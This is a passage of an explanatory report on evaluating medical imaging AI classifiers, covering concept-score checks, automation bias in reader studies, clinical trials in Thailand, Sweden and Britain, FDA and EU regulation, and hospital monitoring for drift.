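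Three radiologists also rated the ten most influential phrases for each of 13 diagnoses. On average, they judged 89.8% of the phrases relevant to the diagnosis and none to be an artefact. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, they judged only 20% relevant, which agrees with the fault CLEAR had found. But the radiologists did not check the phrases against X-rays, so they would still have called "pneumothorax" relevant even if its score responded to chest drains.

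The circularity is a serious problem for phrases that nobody has tested, but it can be avoided. Concept scores are easier to check case by case than many of the diagnoses they help to explain. For example, a radiologist can see whether a scan shows fluid around the lung, but nobody can see depression on a CT scan.

Wu and colleagues also checked ACT's scores without using AUC, by comparing them with the size of the abnormality in 313 scans where annotators had outlined it. The correlation was 0.58 for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, but only 0.17 for lung nodules. A score can correctly indicate that a nodule is present without reflecting its size. Even so, the result gives more reason to trust an audit that points to consolidation than one that points to nodules.

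Researchers can also test a concept score for shortcuts as they would a diagnosis, for example by measuring how well the score for "pneumothorax" works in patients without a chest drain. They could test the score for the phrase about calcified arteries by comparing it with the amount of calcium measured in the scan, among patients of the same age. If the two were unrelated, the score would be measuring some other sign of age, and the audit's name for the depression classifier's shortcut would be wrong.

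## Testing the classifier with clinicians and patients

A classifier can recognise every clinical concept correctly and still leave patients no better off. For patients to benefit, someone must take a usable image, the operating threshold must suit the clinic, and the result must reach a person who can act on it in time. That person must accept correct results and overrule wrong ones, and the treatment must help. AUC measures none of this, so researchers need to observe clinics, test clinicians with and without the classifier, and run randomised trials.

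### Retinal screening in 11 Thai clinics

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients with diabetes, according to Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, whose reply could take ten weeks. Google equipped 11 clinics with a retinopathy classifier that could give a result within minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* describes what Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) learned by observing the clinics and interviewing the nurses.

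The first problem was that the classifier rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months because they fell below a set quality. Few clinics had a room that staff could darken enough for patients' pupils to widen. Nurses had to refer patients with rejected images to a specialist, often at another hospital on another day, even when they thought they could read the image themselves. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, because the classifier ran on a remote computer.

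If a developer tests a classifier only on gradable photographs, the AUC will not reflect the extra referrals that ungradable photographs cause. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have retinopathy that needs treatment, and a fifth of the photographs in each group are ungradable. On the gradable photographs, the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags 72 of 80 people with the disease and 72 of 720 healthy people. The clinic also refers all 200 people with ungradable photographs, 180 of whom are healthy. It therefore refers 252 of the 900 healthy people, so the specificity of the whole screening process is 72%.

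The clinic refers 92 of the 100 diseased patients, but more drop out at each later step. With invented rates:

| Step | Share who get through | Diseased patients left, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result or ungradable photograph | 92% | 92 |
| Nurse makes the referral | 90% | 83 |
| Patient reaches the specialist | 60% | 50 |
| Treatment starts in time | 80% | 40 |

Here a classifier with perfect sensitivity would get only three more patients treated, while raising attendance from 60% to 90% would get 20 more treated. Lowering the threshold could even do harm, because more patients with false positive results would take up the same few appointments.

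The nurse's response also matters, because a nurse who cannot grade retinopathy has little basis for overruling a wrong result. Beede and colleagues found that nurses differed in how well they could assess the photographs.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports better results from a later Thai study, in which the classifier was 94.7% accurate at detecting vision-threatening retinopathy among 7,651 patients. The clinics referred 31.5% of them, for retinopathy, macular edema, ungradable images or poor eyesight. The study shows that the classifier can be accurate in working clinics. But a retinal specialist also checked every image as a safety measure, so the study doesn't show how patients would fare without that check.

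### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Some models predict a patient's outcome instead of what is in the image, and doctors use the prediction to choose a treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

In their example, a hospital wants to give fewer patients with end-stage cancer radiotherapy, which has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Here is the example with invented numbers, for 100 patients of each kind:

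| | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70 | 70 (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumour | 50 | 30 (untreated) |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises because withholding treatment makes the predictions of poor outcomes come true. Effective treatment can also lower the AUC. Suppose 40% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and doctors use a model to identify the high-risk patients and give them a drug that cuts their rate to 10%. The model's AUC then falls from 0.70 to 0.50.

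Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for a model with one yes/no feature, in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. If the treatment harms neither group and the hospital now gives it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUC can't fall. They also prove that a model is useless for doctors' decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after they start using it, because the outcomes haven't changed if the predictions still match them.

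These results apply less directly to diagnosis, because later treatment cannot change whether a mole was a melanoma when it was photographed. They do apply to models that predict survival or future disease from a scan.

### Reader studies and automation bias

Researchers can test how clinicians respond to a classifier without putting patients at risk. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several clinicians read the same images with and without the classifier, often weeks apart so that they forget the cases. The researchers compare both sets of readings with the reference standard. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, gives an example from mammography. Radiologists had a sensitivity of 86% with the software and 83% without it. Their specificity was 79% compared with 77%, and their AUC was 0.89 compared with 0.87. They took about as long per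 case, 149 seconds with the software and 146 without it.

Reader studies usually contain far more disease than a clinic sees, and the readers know that no patient depends on their answers. Both differences can distort the result. *ESR Essentials* cites a review in which software had a higher pooled AUC than radiologists (0.87 versus 0.81) in reader studies of digital mammograms. When researchers compared software with the readings radiologists had made during routine screening, the two performed similarly.

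Reader studies can measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

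| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment's suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, much more often than a real product's would be. If suggestions were wrong 3% of the time, the very experienced group would average 81%, compared with 71% at the experiment's error rate. The table also compares the radiologists' results only between right and wrong suggestions, so it can't show whether they would have done better with no suggestions.

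A classifier can also mislead by failing to mark something. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases while researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% on their own and 39% with the software. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, so these figures give only a rough guide. They suggest that if software misses 15 of 100 cancers, readers who rely on it would miss about five that they would otherwise have found. To make up for that, the software would have to help them find at least five more among the other 85.

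Experience reduced the bias in the mammogram experiment but did not remove it. Training may not remove it either. In a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received language model advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The problem is not limited to computers. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

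Changing the classifier's place in the workflow can prevent some of this. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. A high enough software score sent the case to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The software could therefore add a suspicion, but it could not lead either radiologist to dismiss one during the first reading.

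### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Many developers hope that explanations will help clinicians notice when a classifier is wrong. For example, a heatmap centred on a shoulder should make a doctor doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how a model's help affected diagnoses by 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They first diagnosed two patients on their own and were right 73.0% of the time. They then diagnosed six with the model's help, and a random half of the participants also saw heatmaps. The model was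 deliberately biased for three of the six patients.

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant areas such as bones with low density, a sign of old age. Clinicians who saw only the biased predictions were 11.3 percentage points less accurate than on their own, and those who also saw heatmaps were 9.1 points less accurate. The 2.3-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so even at the upper end, heatmaps would have restored less than two thirds of the lost accuracy.

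Heatmaps don't show clinicians why an area matters, so naming a clinical concept might work better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that detects named features, such as thick branched lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of it. They asked 116 clinicians to diagnose moles first alone, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis plus the features it found, named and outlined on the image.

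The diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' average balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation raised it only to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But compared with the phase without explanations, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the classifier by 18%.

More trust in a classifier is useful only when its outputs are correct. In this study, explanations raised clinicians' agreement with the classifier from 77.1% to 79.5% overall. When the classifier was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. This increase was not statistically significant, but explanations that exposed errors would have lowered agreement. Clinicians' trust in the classifier was also about 7 out of 10 whether it reported high or low certainty.

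A successor study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a gain in accuracy. It had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas, while a camera tracked their eyes. Their accuracy was 79.9% with the classifier's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. This time the classifier showed only its most confident explanation, which may have made it easier to use.

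A gain of 2.8 percentage points amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. The dermatologists had also diagnosed every image once before they saw the explanations, so some of the gain could come from a second look. The researchers consider this unlikely, because studies of radiologists suggest that doctors remember few of the images they have read. But a second look can help even someone who does not remember the first. Showing half the dermatologists the explanations first would have separated the two effects.

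The new classifier also computes its diagnosis and its list of features in separate output layers, so the features no longer determine the diagnosis as they did in 2024. The list may still have helped the dermatologists, because a correctly listed feature can draw a doctor's attention to something in the mole even if the classifier didn't use it.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. A classifier's predictions made them more accurate, but adding heatmaps did not significantly improve their accuracy further.

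| Study | On their own | With the classifier | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | not measured | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The last column is slightly higher in every row, so explanations may help a little. But the experiments don't show that clinicians who are given an explanation will reliably notice when a classifier uses a shortcut, so developers have to find shortcuts before release.

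### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the classifier, so a difference in outcomes can be attributed to its use. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the largest such trial in cancer screening, which randomised 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022.

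In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for them. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which women discover between screenings or within two years of their last one. A screening method that misses more dangerous cancers should have more of them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

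| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with software, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the researchers' preset criterion for non-inferiority, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The trial did not show that the software reduces interval cancers, and it would have needed more than five times as many women for a difference of this size to be statistically significant. Non-inferiority is still useful because radiologists did far fewer readings.

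The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may not all reflect a benefit to patients. Screening with software found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. That left 65 more women with a cancer diagnosis in the software group, although the two groups were almost the same size. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, and finding them early may help. Others may never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Both kinds raise sensitivity. Adding 65 cancers to those found by screening in the control group would raise its sensitivity from 73.8% to 77.9%, even if the number of interval cancers stayed the same.

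The software group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

### Faster reports but no faster diagnosis

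A British trial shows that a classifier can work as intended and still change nothing for patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. The software had shown high sensitivity and specificity in earlier tests, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays at five hospital trusts, and the software reordered the queue only on randomly chosen days.

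| Median time from X-ray to | Reordered queue | Usual queue |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the time to the report differed significantly, not the stage of the cancers at diagnosis. In Navarro-Ballester's terms, the software had some workflow validity but no clinical validity.

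The 13 hours saved are about 1% of the typical wait for a CT scan. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays at once and arrange the next tests. Only 172 of the 13,347 CT scans were done on the same day as the X-ray. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious X-rays for a CT scan that day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days.

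A classifier can speed up care when clinicians are ready to act on its result. Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centres in which software detected blocked brain arteries on CT scans and alerted the whole team by group message. Doctors began removing the clots about 11 minutes sooner. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

The British result applies only to reordering the queue, because the software's findings were available on all days of the trial. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that radiology reported as normal but the software classified as abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-ray was abnormal in both readings. Using the software's findings to prompt a second look at those 53 X-rays might have brought some diagnoses forward.

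But it would also mean a lot of extra work. The software and the radiology report disagreed on 30% of all X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing to act on in 81%. (The abstract's figure of 6,750 actionable cases includes 1,756 that nobody reviewed.)

### What a successful trial leaves untested

The Swedish trial challenges concept-level validation. Its result does not depend on which signs of cancer the software responds to, so nobody had to test whether it recognises an irregular mass or a spiculated margin. Doctors prescribe drugs that trials have shown to work, even when they don't fully understand the mechanism. By the same reasoning, a screening programme like the Swedish one could adopt this software without knowing how it reads a mammogram.

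That argument is sound for the software, clinics and patients in the trial. But the trial used one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists, and did not record race or ethnicity. The case for concept tests is that other screening programmes may differ in these respects. Some evidence suggests that such software also helps outside the trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests. The study was not randomised, however, so the women or their radiologists may also have differed between the two groups.

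The software also changes faster than anyone can repeat a trial. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its software, and its final results came out more than four years after the first woman joined. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%) but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). In the Swedish trial, the top score determined which women's mammograms went to a second reader, so an update could change whose mammograms are read twice.

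Developers can detect such a change without concept tests by running both versions on stored images and comparing the scores. A breakdown by concept would also show which kinds of cancer the new version finds more or less often.

Concept tests are most useful for rare failures. Suppose 2% of breast cancers have an unusual appearance, or about eight of the 420 cancers in the software group. If the software and the radiologists missed all eight, sensitivity would drop by less than two percentage points, which is well within the trial's margin of error. A developer who collects 100 mammograms of cancers with that appearance can test for this directly.

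Concept tests can't replace trials either. Perfect scores on tests of nodules and every other finding would not have predicted the British result, because the delay was in the hospitals, not the software.

Both kinds of test may miss some harms. Doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres began using software that marks polyps during colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that in procedures without the software, they found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced, but in only 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the software may not have caused the drop. To find out, hospitals would have to keep measuring how well their doctors perform without it.

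## What regulators and hospitals require

Few imaging classifiers go through a randomised trial like the Swedish one before hospitals buy them, because neither US nor EU law generally requires it. Manufacturers mainly have to show that the product works as intended and is safe enough for the patients it is meant for. They don't have to show which clinical concepts a classifier uses, although some rules come close to requiring this.

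### Three routes to the US market

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, about three quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A companion page, IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways*, divides them by route:

| Route | What the manufacturer has to show | Devices | Share |
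|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | a new kind of device with low to moderate risk is reasonably safe and effective | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | a high-risk device is safe and effective, usually with clinical evidence of its own | 21 | 1.3% |

Two devices are substantially equivalent if they have the same intended use and any technical differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A new classifier can therefore reach the market by comparison with an older one, even if nobody has shown that the older one helps patients, and even if the two have learned different shortcuts.

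Some types of device also have binding rules. For software that helps doctors diagnose lesions suspected of being cancer, US regulations require evidence that readers perform better with it. The test images must include enough cases from each important subgroup to estimate performance in it. Subgroups may be defined, for example, by confounders, other diseases or how the image was taken. A chest drain would be such a confounder in a pneumothorax test, but the regulation doesn't list particular findings, so the manufacturer and the FDA's reviewers have to think of them.

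### What the FDA wants to see

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes the evidence in the most detail, but it is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Its recommendations will not be legally binding even when it is final.

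In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to set their criteria for success before the study, give clinical reasons for them and include enough patients to test them. Developers should not see the test data, and the people who determine the reference standard should not see the classifier's output. Manufacturers should explain how they chose the operating threshold and whether they calibrated the scores. They should report any differences between the version they tested and the version they will sell.

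The main evidence for software that assists doctors is usually a reader study, though the classifier's own performance matters more when the software is more autonomous. The FDA does not set a single minimum sensitivity or AUC for all devices, because the acceptable figure depends on the intended use.

The draft also asks for results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site, imaging equipment and "disease variables". Unless the manufacturer makes a claim about a particular subgroup, the study needs only a "reasonable" number of patients in it, which can be too few to test that subgroup statistically. With 20 cases in a subgroup, a manufacturer could report a sensitivity of 90% and still miss a serious weakness.

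The FDA warns in the draft that a model may learn spurious features, especially if different groups of patients come from different sites. Its main remedies are diverse test data and subgroup analysis. In the validation section, the FDA does not ask manufacturers to edit a finding out of an image or show that a diagnosis depends on it. The closest recommendation is for evidence of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to, but this applies to devices that resemble survey questionnaires and measure poorly defined properties of a patient.

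The draft asks for a description of the model's inputs, features, design and training that is detailed enough for a competent specialist to build an equivalent model. This would help a reviewer spot a problem in the training data, but it wouldn't show which features of an image produced a particular score.

### Changes planned in advance

Manufacturers often want to retrain a classifier after it reaches the market. With a predetermined change control plan, they can agree on certain changes with the FDA beforehand and make them without a new application each time (Mondaq, *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*). The current rules are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely effects.

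For example, a manufacturer might plan to add images from a new scanner to the training data. The plan could allow release of the retrained model only if sensitivity stays above 88% and specificity above 90% on a fixed test set. A change outside the plan, such as a new diagnosis, may need a new application. IntuitionLabs reports that one industry analysis counted 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, of which 30 had such a plan.

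If the fixed test set contains mostly pneumothoraces with chest drains, a retrained classifier could get worse at finding untreated ones and still pass the plan's tests. Adding a minimum sensitivity for images without drains would prevent this, and the manufacturer would have to label the test set only once.

### Two European laws

In the European Union, an imaging classifier with a medical purpose falls under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Most diagnostic software is in class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an independent organisation appointed by a national authority, has to assess it before sale. The manufacturer submits a clinical evaluation, which for software follows the three-part scheme of the international regulators, and has to keep collecting clinical data after launch. The regulation doesn't prescribe particular metrics or a minimum sensitivity.

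The second law is the AI Act, which treats such classifiers as high-risk AI systems. Developers must use data that are sufficiently representative of the intended patients and check for bias. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. Developers must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias.

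These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI sets 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act originally set August 2027 for these products. A key reason for the delay was that many of the technical standards and guidelines companies need were not ready, according to Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025).

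Lawmakers also considered exempting medical devices from the Act's direct requirements. The European Parliament voted in March 2026 to move product laws to a different part of the Act, as IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* describes, but the final deal did not do this for medical technology. Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* concludes that the question is settled and that both laws apply. However, DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* described a separate proposal from the European Commission's health department that would take medical devices out of the high-risk rules unless the Commission later put them back. That proposal was still under negotiation before the Omnibus passed.

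| | FDA draft guidance | EU Medical Device Regulation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status for imaging classifiers | draft, not binding | in force | high-risk duties from August 2028 |
| Performance measures | chosen for the intended use, with preset criteria | chosen by the manufacturer for the intended use | accuracy and its metrics stated in the instructions |
| Subgroups | demographics, disease variables, site, equipment | no fixed list | specific groups, where appropriate |
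| Explanation | how the model, threshold and calibration work | no specific duty to explain a score | output that overseers can interpret |
| Test of clinical concepts | none named | none named | none named |

A heatmap might satisfy a loose reading of "interpret" in the AI Act. But heatmaps did little to help clinicians notice biased predictions in experiments, so they would be a poor substitute for testing what the diagnosis depends on. Future standards could be more specific.

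### The evidence behind cleared devices

The number of devices has grown faster than the evidence for them. IntuitionLabs, counting by decision date, reports that the FDA authorised 226 AI-enabled devices in 2023, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025. The studies of the evidence for these devices cover earlier, smaller versions of the FDA's list.

Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public summaries of 903 devices. About 56% of the summaries reported a clinical performance study, and 24% stated that no such study had been done. Of the 505 devices with a study, only 8% had a prospective one, planned before the data were collected, and 2% had a randomised one. Results were reported by sex for 29% and by age group for 23%.

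IntuitionLabs cites a separate review of 691 devices, which found that 1.6% of their public summaries referred to data from a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes. Both reviews relied on public summaries, which the FDA says leave out most of what manufacturers submit. A subgroup result missing from a summary may therefore be in the confidential file, which a hospital choosing between two products can't see.

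European evidence is even harder to find. Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, identified four FDA-authorised products for analysing digital pathology slides and at least nine with European approval. They had to rely partly on AI-guided web searches to find the European products, and they cite criticism that European approvals disclose too little about training and validation data. EU law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which excludes most imaging software.

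Recalls show some of what goes wrong after clearance. In the review of 691 devices, 5.8% had been recalled, mostly because of software defects. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The researchers linked recalls to missing clinical validation and noted that most recalled devices had not gone through a clinical trial.

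This does not prove that more validation would have prevented the recalls. Few devices of any kind have been tested in a trial, so most recalled devices would lack one even if trials made no difference. The type of company may also matter, since publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls. A trial of diagnostic accuracy might not reveal a software fault that attaches a result to the wrong patient.

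Recalls also miss the faults that concept tests are meant to find. A classifier that overlooks subtle fractures doesn't crash or display an error message, so the pattern may go unnoticed unless someone compares its misses across many patients.

### Reporting a result and meeting a bar

Three checklists tell researchers what to include in a published study:

| Checklist | Type of study | What it adds |
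|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | diagnostic accuracy | 18 new or modified items on datasets, the AI test, its evaluation, and bias and fairness |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | models that predict a diagnosis or outcome | 27 items that apply to both traditional statistics and machine learning, including calibration and fairness |
| CLAIM (2020, updated 2024) | AI in medical imaging | items on image data, reference standard, testing, explanation methods and analysis of errors |

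CLAIM comes closest to concept-level validation. Researchers who use it should describe any method they used to explain the model and how they validated that method, and should analyse cases the model got wrong. A team that does this might discover that most of the pneumothoraces its model missed were in patients without a chest drain. But the team could also report a heatmap and a few example errors without testing any concepts.

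Researchers could follow every item in the STARD-AI reporting checklist and still report a sensitivity of only 55%. Readers could see from the report that the classifier missed nearly half the positive cases, but they would have to judge separately whether that is acceptable, because the checklist does not set a minimum sensitivity.

The same distinction applies to a newer project, ROADMAP, which defines 207 performance metrics in machine-readable form. *AI Metrics Taxonomy Aims to Standardise Medical Evaluation* explains that ROADMAP gives developers, regulators and buyers a common vocabulary. This would help with confusions like the one over "mean average precision", but ROADMAP doesn't set passing scores for any of the metrics.

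A performance requirement needs a threshold and a rule for deciding whether a result meets it. The trial of IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised, had both. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, set endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity in advance. The system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the system would have failed under a stricter rule that required the lower end of the interval to exceed the endpoint.

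### A hospital's test before use

Regulatory clearance doesn't establish how well a classifier will perform on a particular hospital's scanners and patients. A common test is to run the software for a while without showing its output to anyone treating patients, then compare that output with the final diagnoses. The test also shows how often the software rejects images, which was a serious problem in the Thai clinics.

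If 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs about 2,000 consecutive scans to include 100 cases. If the classifier finds 85 of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 77% to 91%. That would be compatible with a manufacturer's reported sensitivity of 90%, but also with a much lower one. The hospital could save time by taking 100 known cases from its archive, though archived cases may be more obvious or already treated.

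The hospital also needs a threshold that its staff can manage. Here are invented results for a department with 200 scans a day, ten of them showing the disease:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases flagged per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 93% | 8.5 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 88% | 9.0 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 78% | 9.5 | 42 |

If radiologists can give priority to 35 scans a day, 0.4 is the lowest workable threshold. Lowering it to 0.3 would flag one more case every two days, along with 38 more false alarms. The department should confirm the threshold on a separate set of scans, because the best threshold in one sample partly reflects chance.

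Hospitals cannot always choose a classifier's threshold. The FDA draft refers to devices with several predefined operating points, and a hospital can select one of those. If a product has a single fixed threshold that causes too many false alarms, the hospital has to ask the manufacturer to change it or buy a different product.

### Monitoring for drift and re-testing

A classifier's performance can drift as patients, scanners or staff habits change. The FDA's draft describes a plan for monitoring such changes, including those in disease prevalence, image inputs and users' behaviour. The agency generally does not require a plan for 510(k) devices, which make up most of the list, but it may require one for a De Novo or high-risk device. All device manufacturers must still handle complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

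The easiest thing for a hospital to monitor is the share of scans the classifier flags, because it doesn't require diagnoses. If the classifier normally flags 12% of 1,000 scans a week, the weekly count will vary around 120 with a standard deviation of about 10. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off if the count fell below 89 or rose above 151.

An average can hide a failing scanner, just as it can hide a failing subgroup. Suppose a new scanner takes a fifth of the images and the classifier flags 24% of them. The weekly total rises only to 144, which is too low to trigger an alarm. Counted separately, the new scanner's 200 images would produce 48 flags, above that scanner's own limit of about 38.

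Even separate counts may not reveal a fall in sensitivity. At 1% prevalence, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags about 108 of 1,000 scans, 99 of them false alarms. If its sensitivity drops to 50%, it still flags about 104. The hospital has to find out which patients had the disease to detect the drop.

Detecting a drop in sensitivity takes time. Suppose a hospital sees 40 patients with the disease each month and the classifier normally misses four. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it will miss about eight a month, which is within three standard deviations of normal. After three months it will have missed about 24 of 120, just over the three-standard-deviation limit of 22. By then, about 12 more patients than usual will have received a false negative result.

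The diagnoses also have to be made independently of the classifier. Suppose it flags 80 of 100 diseased patients, and further tests confirm them all. Of the 20 it misses, only five return with symptoms during the hospital's follow-up period. Its sensitivity will appear to be 80 out of 85, or 94%, when it is really 80%. Checking a random sample of the scans it called negative would reduce this error.

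Planned changes are easier to handle because the hospital knows when to test. Before a software update, it can run the old and new versions on the same stored images. If the two versions give different results on 24 of 400 images, experts only need to review those 24 to learn which version is more accurate on the set. A new scanner is harder to test because the stored images come from the old one. The hospital needs a sample of images from the new scanner, and should check their format as well as the diagnoses. One department at Mount Sinai, for example, stored its X-rays with black and white reversed.

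### Where concept checks would fit

Concept checks could fit into each of these steps without a new type of approval. A manufacturer could treat findings and treatments as "disease variables" in the FDA's subgroup analysis, add them to the fixed test set in a change control plan, and publish the results in the instructions for use. A hospital could rerun the checks on the same small labelled set after every update.

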